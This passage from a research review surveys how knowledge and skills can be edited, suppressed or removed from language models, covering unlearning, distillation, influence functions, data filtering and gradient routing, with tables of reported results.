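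ROME was much less successful than the other methods at correcting even the example it was given. Lei and colleagues attribute this to ROME changing only a middle MLP layer, whereas reasoning depends on components throughout the model. That fits the evidence that attention heads take part in deduction. But ROME also had to be adapted to a task without a subject or a stored answer, so this test can't show how much the choice of layer mattered.

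Lei and colleagues define reasoning editing as changing one reasoning pattern while preserving factual knowledge and other reasoning. But their measure of locality covers only other reasoning problems, so the model could have lost facts during the reshaping or the edit without affecting the scores.

### Running the same layers twice

Another way to alter a skill is to run some of the model's layers twice, without changing any weights. For example, a six-layer model could run its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6. David Ng proposed this method. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) builds on Ng's work and reports that earlier experiments improved reasoning scores by 5–16%. The right block of layers to repeat differs between models, and finding it by trial and error takes hours.

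CircuitProbe predicts which block to repeat by measuring how much each layer changes the residual stream. It looks for early layers where the size of the change settles down, and for late layers where the change is unusually large. Panuganti calls these blocks "reasoning circuits" and tested the effect of repeating them on 250 questions about school mathematics, causes, logical deduction and dates:

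| Model | Weights | Normal | With repeated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% |

All four smaller models improved and both larger ones got worse. TinyLlama gave 25 more correct answers, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave only one more. On a separate reasoning test, repeating three layers raised Mistral's score from 29.4% to 70.6%. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test may have been very small. Mistral also got worse on the 250 questions, which is another reason to be cautious about that gain.

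It is also unclear whether these blocks are specific to reasoning. In the larger Qwen model, repeating an early block raised scores for both emotional intelligence and mathematics. Panuganti reports no test of fact recall, so the effect on recall is unknown. The early block starts at layer 3, and other models look up facts about a subject at a similar depth, so repeating it could plausibly change what the model retrieves as well as how it reasons.

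None of the experiments in this section compared editing a skill with editing an equally large set of facts. In the German experiment, a researcher could use the same decomposition to suppress a group of unrelated facts that contributes as much to the model's predictions as German does, with the same amount of training text and the same limit on damage to English. If suppressing the facts meant editing many more parts, that would suggest the skill was easier to isolate. Without this comparison, the German edit may have succeeded because German text is distinctive, rather than because skills differ from facts.

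## Can facts be removed while skills are kept, or the reverse?

A developer could undo the German edit by resetting one number, so the edit only *suppressed* the ability. Suppression blocks an output but leaves most of what produces it in the weights. To *remove* the ability, a developer would have to delete what produces the output.

A model fails to answer questions about a fact whether the fact has been removed or is only hidden, so researchers tell the two apart by training the model a little further and measuring how much of the missing knowledge returns. A hidden fact may return even if this training never mentions it, while a removed fact has to be taught again.

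Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

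where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition only suits facts that a model can't guess or work out from other knowledge.

### Do unlearned facts come back?

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, retraining on some can't teach the model the others. If its accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers anyway, those facts were still in its weights.

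They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and WMDP, a set of questions that serves as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. They tried three unlearning methods:

- *Gradient difference* trains the model to do worse on the facts it should forget and to keep doing well on other text.
- *RMU* disturbs the model's activations in certain layers when the text concerns the unwanted topic, and preserves them otherwise.
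- The third method trains the model on all the wrong answers to each multiple-choice question.

In the main comparison, they considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

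For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The share of facts that came back can be lower than this rate, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%, regaining about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

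When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, the model still recovered much of its accuracy on dates, so the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the failure.

Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts they had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned it on randomly generated birth years for invented people, then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Since guessing would give a rate of at least 25%, those two methods may have removed most of the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then delete them will make unlearning look more effective than it is for ordinary facts.

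They also checked whether the test could detect facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the first half of the network had not changed. After retraining on other birthdays, accuracy on the target birthdays rose to 83%. The test can still miss hidden facts, particularly if an unlearning method hides each one in a different part of the model.

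Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, studied RMU and another method, LLMU, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the model's performance from before unlearning. Simply rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Both methods also noticeably reduced the model's general abilities, LLMU usually more than RMU. A developer could therefore weaken a model's skills without removing the facts from its weights.

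### Editing the lookup or the extraction

The three-step account of recall suggests why unlearned facts return. In the last step, attention heads extract an attribute from the subject's vector. An unlearning method that disrupts only this step leaves the attributes in the vector, so another prompt or a little retraining may recover them.

Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) by restricting edits to different parts of three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. One set of edits changed only the MLP layers that look up facts. To find these layers for facts about athletes' sports, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's output and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. Other edits changed the components that causal tracing and similar methods selected for their effect on the final answer. These edits changed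 extraction components more than lookup layers.

In the main test, the researchers trained each model to give a new, incorrect sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format. Only the lookup edits carried over well. With them, the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than with the other edits.

The researchers then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Classifiers applied to the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after some of the output-traced edits, but much less often after lookup edits.

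Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit. But their results suggest that, when choosing where to edit, it helps to know what a layer does as well as how much it affects the answer. It doesn't seem necessary to know how the layer works in detail, since the Google DeepMind team couldn't explain the lookup neuron by neuron, but knowing where it happens was enough to guide an edit.

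However, the evidence on retraining comes from a single task. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, relearning half of the players naturally restored the rest, so the test was not very informative. With the varied facts in CounterFact, the model recovered little after retraining, whichever editing method the researchers had used. The lookup edits held up better on CounterFact when the researchers rephrased the questions, and they had fewer side effects on similar facts.

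The main edits also replaced each sport with another one, so a model may resist retraining because it learned the new answer rather than because it lost the old one. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths to most facts, so editing the usual lookup layers might leave another path intact.

### A small trigger for reciting text

Access and storage may also be separate in verbatim memorisation. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied GPT-Neo-125M, a small model that could continue 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts exactly. They shortened the opening of each excerpt until the model stopped following the original, to find the point at which it either begins to recite or produces different text.

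In one example, an article opens by describing a man called Marek as a Polish weightlifter. The memorised text then has a full stop, but the model prefers "who". Lasy and colleagues looked for two circuits:

- A *decision circuit* affects whether the model chooses the full stop and starts to recite.
- A *continuation circuit* affects whether the model stays with the memorised text once the full stop is in place.

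The decision circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest continuation circuit had only 14. When the researchers patched the decision circuit with activations from the other branch, the share of cases in which the model continued with the memorised word fell from 97% to 12%. The circuit also worked on other kinds of text, such as computer code from GitHub, where the share fell from 77.6% to 9.3%. The continuation circuits were much less successful at starting a recitation.

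Stopping a recitation was also easier than causing one. On web pages, patching the continuation circuit in the opposite direction raised the share of memorised words only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a circuit can prevent recitation just by promoting other words, whereas starting it may need something specific to the type of text.

The researchers contrast their small circuits with earlier work by Stoehr and colleagues, in which memorised passages survived changes to the weights that seemed most involved. To explain the difference, they propose that a compact trigger starts the recitation while the passage itself is spread through the model. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't locate the stored text. The size of the trigger also depends on the measure. The decision circuit was small when it had to preserve the memorised word's lead over the alternative,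 but it needed 6–12% of the connections to preserve the memorised word's own score. It also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from carefully matched examples.

If the hypothesis is right, blocking the trigger would be an efficient way to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text. But this would suppress the text rather than remove it, so the text could return through another route or, as Merullo and colleagues warn of the curvature edit, after further training.

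### Removing a skill

The test Deeb and Roger use for facts doesn't work for skills. If a model has unlearned multiplication and a researcher retrains it on some products, its accuracy on other products should rise even if the skill was completely gone, because the examples teach the rule. They give coding as an example of a capability their test can't cover, and they filtered WMDP partly to remove questions that depend on skills.

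Testing whether a skill has been removed therefore requires a comparison with a model that never had it. If the unlearned model relearns the skill much faster than the other model learns it, some of the skill was probably still there. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with small models trained from scratch. One model learned English and Korean, and the researchers tried to remove Korean. Another learned arithmetic alongside English text, and they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained an *oracle*, a model with the same design whose training data left out the unwanted material.

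The researchers first trained the original model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both wanted and unwanted material, until the two behaved almost identically. Matching the outputs did not fully remove the unwanted skill. When they retrained both models on the unwanted material, the original model recovered the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. A new model with random weights, trained to match the oracle in the same way, learned the skill about as slowly as the oracle did.

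*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the *teacher*. If the teacher suppresses Korean, the student learns to behave like a model without Korean. It has no hidden Korean to recover because it never receives the teacher's weights.

Lee and colleagues used distillation to strengthen ordinary unlearning, which needs no oracle. They suppressed the skill with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which makes the model as uncertain as possible on the unwanted material), then distilled the suppressed model into a new one. With each method, the new model relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

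The quality of the unlearning step limited how much protection distillation gave. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation then gave less protection than it did after MaxEnt.

Distilling a whole new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They called this method UNDO. It sets the weights to

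$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start training, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation from the undamaged suppressed model then restores the abilities that the developer wants to keep.

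Damaging the model more gave more protection against relearning, but the damage took longer to repair. Relearning Korean was noticeably slower even at $\alpha = 0.2$, while the benefit for multiplication and division became meaningful only at about $\alpha = 0.55$. At its strongest setting, the method protected as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

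These experiments show that developers can remove a skill from a small model while keeping a closely related one. They provide less evidence about whether facts survive. Lee and colleagues measured how well the language model still predicted English text, which depends on both grammar and facts. Korean, like German, combines vocabulary and grammar, so multiplication is the better example of a skill, although small models may memorise some of the products.

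The same method gave weaker results on facts. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model, to remove the knowledge tested by the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability, whereas UNDO had been clearly better on Korean and arithmetic.

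These results don't establish that skills are easier to remove than facts. For WMDP, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, so each weight kept three quarters of its value. This was much less damage than was needed to improve the removal of arithmetic. They repaired the model using text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data, and they think this shortage explains the weaker results. A fair comparison would remove facts and skills from the same model with the same amount of damage and repair.

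### Which documents teach a fact or a skill?

Unlearning and distillation both start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer could instead keep the material out of the training data if the documents that teach it are easy to identify. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated which documents matter for facts and for reasoning.

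They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. For a document $x$, the influence is

$$-\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x),$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L(x)$ is the loss on the document, and the symbol $\nabla$ gives the sensitivity of each to the weights. The matrix $H$ is the curvature, which they approximated with a refinement of K-FAC. A document has a large influence if it pushes the weights in directions that the answer depends on. Since the formula divides by the curvature, flat directions count for more. This fits the idea that a few documents can determine a rare fact stored in such directions.

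The researchers calculated the influence of 5 million documents on two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 math questions, which it worked through step by step. The math questions involved short sums, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations.

| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
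|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The models mostly relied on different documents for each factual question. For mathematics, a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. One such document was a short JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Individual documents also usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones.

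Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 short sums in documents outside the top 500. These answers were in the sample, but the models apparently didn't rely on them much.

The contrast is less clear in the larger model, where the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. The researchers think this may be noise, but they also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. It is therefore safer to say that a fact depends on documents specific to it than to say that it depends on only a few documents.

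The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, so the most important documents for mathematics could be rare ones outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. They measured influence only through the MLP weights, which leaves out any learning in the attention heads.

### Filtering the training data

These findings give a reason to expect filtering to work better for facts than for skills. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the documents it should remove. If a fact appears in 200 documents, ten remain. That is probably too few for the model to store the fact well, since the models Allen-Zhu and Li trained needed more exposures. If a million documents demonstrate a procedure, 50,000 remain, and they all show the same rule.

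A skill can also survive a much more effective filter than this. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock needed only 30% of the possible sums to learn the rule, so a filter that removed the other 70% would not have stopped it. The same filter applied to random facts would have removed 70% of them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge. They removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. One filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8–9% of documents. A gentler version, used in the final stage of training, ran a classifier on those documents and removed only the ones it flagged.

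The researchers tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the original questions, so they kept only questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also created a second test in which the model never saw the options together. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall overall.

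The filtered models also kept much of their protection when trained further on the missing subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text. That is over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted topics. This is what we'd expect if filtering keeps the knowledge out and circuit breaking only hides it.

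The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had lost the facts but could still read and use them, which is the clearest example so far of facts being lost while a skill remains. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search for the information. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the supplied passage, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of methods worked when the models were both trained further and given the passage.

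Adding false information worked less well than leaving true information out. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents containing deliberately incorrect biology into the training data, which gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

These experiments support only the argument about facts, because the researchers didn't try to filter out a skill. They compare their results with work on toxic text, where filtering did not consistently make models safer. They think the results differ because precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as writing abusive text doesn't require such knowledge. This explanation resembles the argument about skills, but a tendency isn't the same as a skill.

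The oracles trained by Lee and colleagues are a counterexample to a strict rule. Filtering kept Korean out of one model and prevented the other from learning multiplication and division well. Both filters were nearly perfect by design, since Korean has its own script and the multiplication problems came from a separate synthetic dataset. Filtering depends on whether someone can pick out the documents that teach the unwanted fact or skill. That is usually easier for facts about one subject than for a general skill such as logical inference, which appears in text on every subject.

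Another drawback of filtering is that the developer must train the model from the beginning, although the filters used by O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1% to the computation. Removing 8–9% of documents may also have harmed abilities that their tests didn't measure.

### Building in weights that can be removed

A developer may want to keep the unwanted documents but confine what they teach to a part of the model that is easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each document can change. In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the change by a mask $m$:

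$$\Delta w = -\eta\, m(x, w)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If $m = 1$, document $x$ can change weight $w$, and if $m = 0$, it can't. A developer could route documents about virology to a small block of neurons and prevent them from changing anything else. Setting that block to zero after training should remove most of what those documents taught, while the rest of the model keeps what it learned from other text.

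With this method, developers choose where the model stores a fact instead of having to find it. They don't need to explain how the neurons in the block store virology, just as Dugan and colleagues don't need to explain an MLP to swap it for one with different facts. The method requires labelled documents, but labelling errors can do less harm than they do with a filter.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains why, using an improved version of the method called selective gradient masking. Unlabelled biology documents mostly changed the weights already set aside for biology. Labelled documents had presumably made those weights good at predicting biology text, so similar documents continued to train them. Data filtering has no such safeguard, so a document it misses can train the whole model.

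The comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering* also shows how filtering can damage neighbouring knowledge. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, which left biological facts in articles on other subjects. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The developer has to either keep some of the unwanted knowledge or lose useful subjects. Routing is meant to avoid this choice by training the model on all the data.

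*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a related idea to verbatim memorisation. It sets aside a group of neurons and switches on the same subset of them each time a given sequence appears. The other neurons train on all the text, so they tend to learn what sequences have in common. Each set-aside neuron trains only on the sequences that switch it on, which makes these neurons well suited to storing exact wording.

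In experiments with simple stories, training with memorisation sinks isolated the memorised sequences in models of several sizes. These models had high loss on sequences they had seen repeatedly, while a normally trained model had almost none. The method depends on recognising repeated text, and it isolated the memorised text less well when the labels identifying each sequence were wrong half the time. It also failed when each sequence activated too large a share of the set-aside neurons, possibly because training on other sequences then overwrote what those neurons had stored.

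Both approaches suit material that a developer can label, such as articles on a subject or repeated passages. Routing a general skill would be harder. Arithmetic, for example, appears in sports reports, recipes and bank statements. If a developer labelled all of them, much of what the model learned from them about sport, cooking and money would also go into the removable weights.

### What came back

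The table compares the experiments that measured removal or suppression directly. They used different models and different amounts of retraining afterward, so the last column is not a ranking of the methods.

| Fact or skill | Method | Lost | Spared | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from original training | Gradient difference or RMU (Deeb and Roger) | Much of the accuracy on the target facts | At least 95% of accuracy on other material | Yes, with a recovery rate of at least 88% |
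| Invented birthdays | Gradient difference or wrong answers (Deeb and Roger) | Much of the accuracy on the birthdays | At least 95% of accuracy on other material | Mostly not, with a recovery rate below 35% |
| Athletes' sports | Edits guided by causal tracing (Guo and colleagues) | Direct answers | Other facts, with more side effects | Up to 63% |
| Athletes' sports | Edits to lookup layers (Guo and colleagues) | Direct and multiple-choice answers | Other facts, with fewer side effects | About 20% |
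| Verbatim passages | Patching the decision circuit (Lasy and colleagues) | Memorised next word, from 97% to 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Korean; multiplication and division | Unlearning alone (Lee and colleagues) | Nearly all of the skill with the best methods | English; addition and subtraction | Yes, quickly |
| Korean; multiplication and division | Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | Nearly all of the skill with the best methods | English; addition and subtraction | Slowly, at best almost as slowly as in a model trained on filtered data |
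| Facts tested by WMDP | UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | Accuracy on WMDP | General knowledge, with MMLU 4.88% lower | More slowly than after unlearning alone |
| Weapons-related biology | Filtering the training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Closed-book answers | General abilities and use of a supplied text | Only partly, after 300 million tokens of related text |
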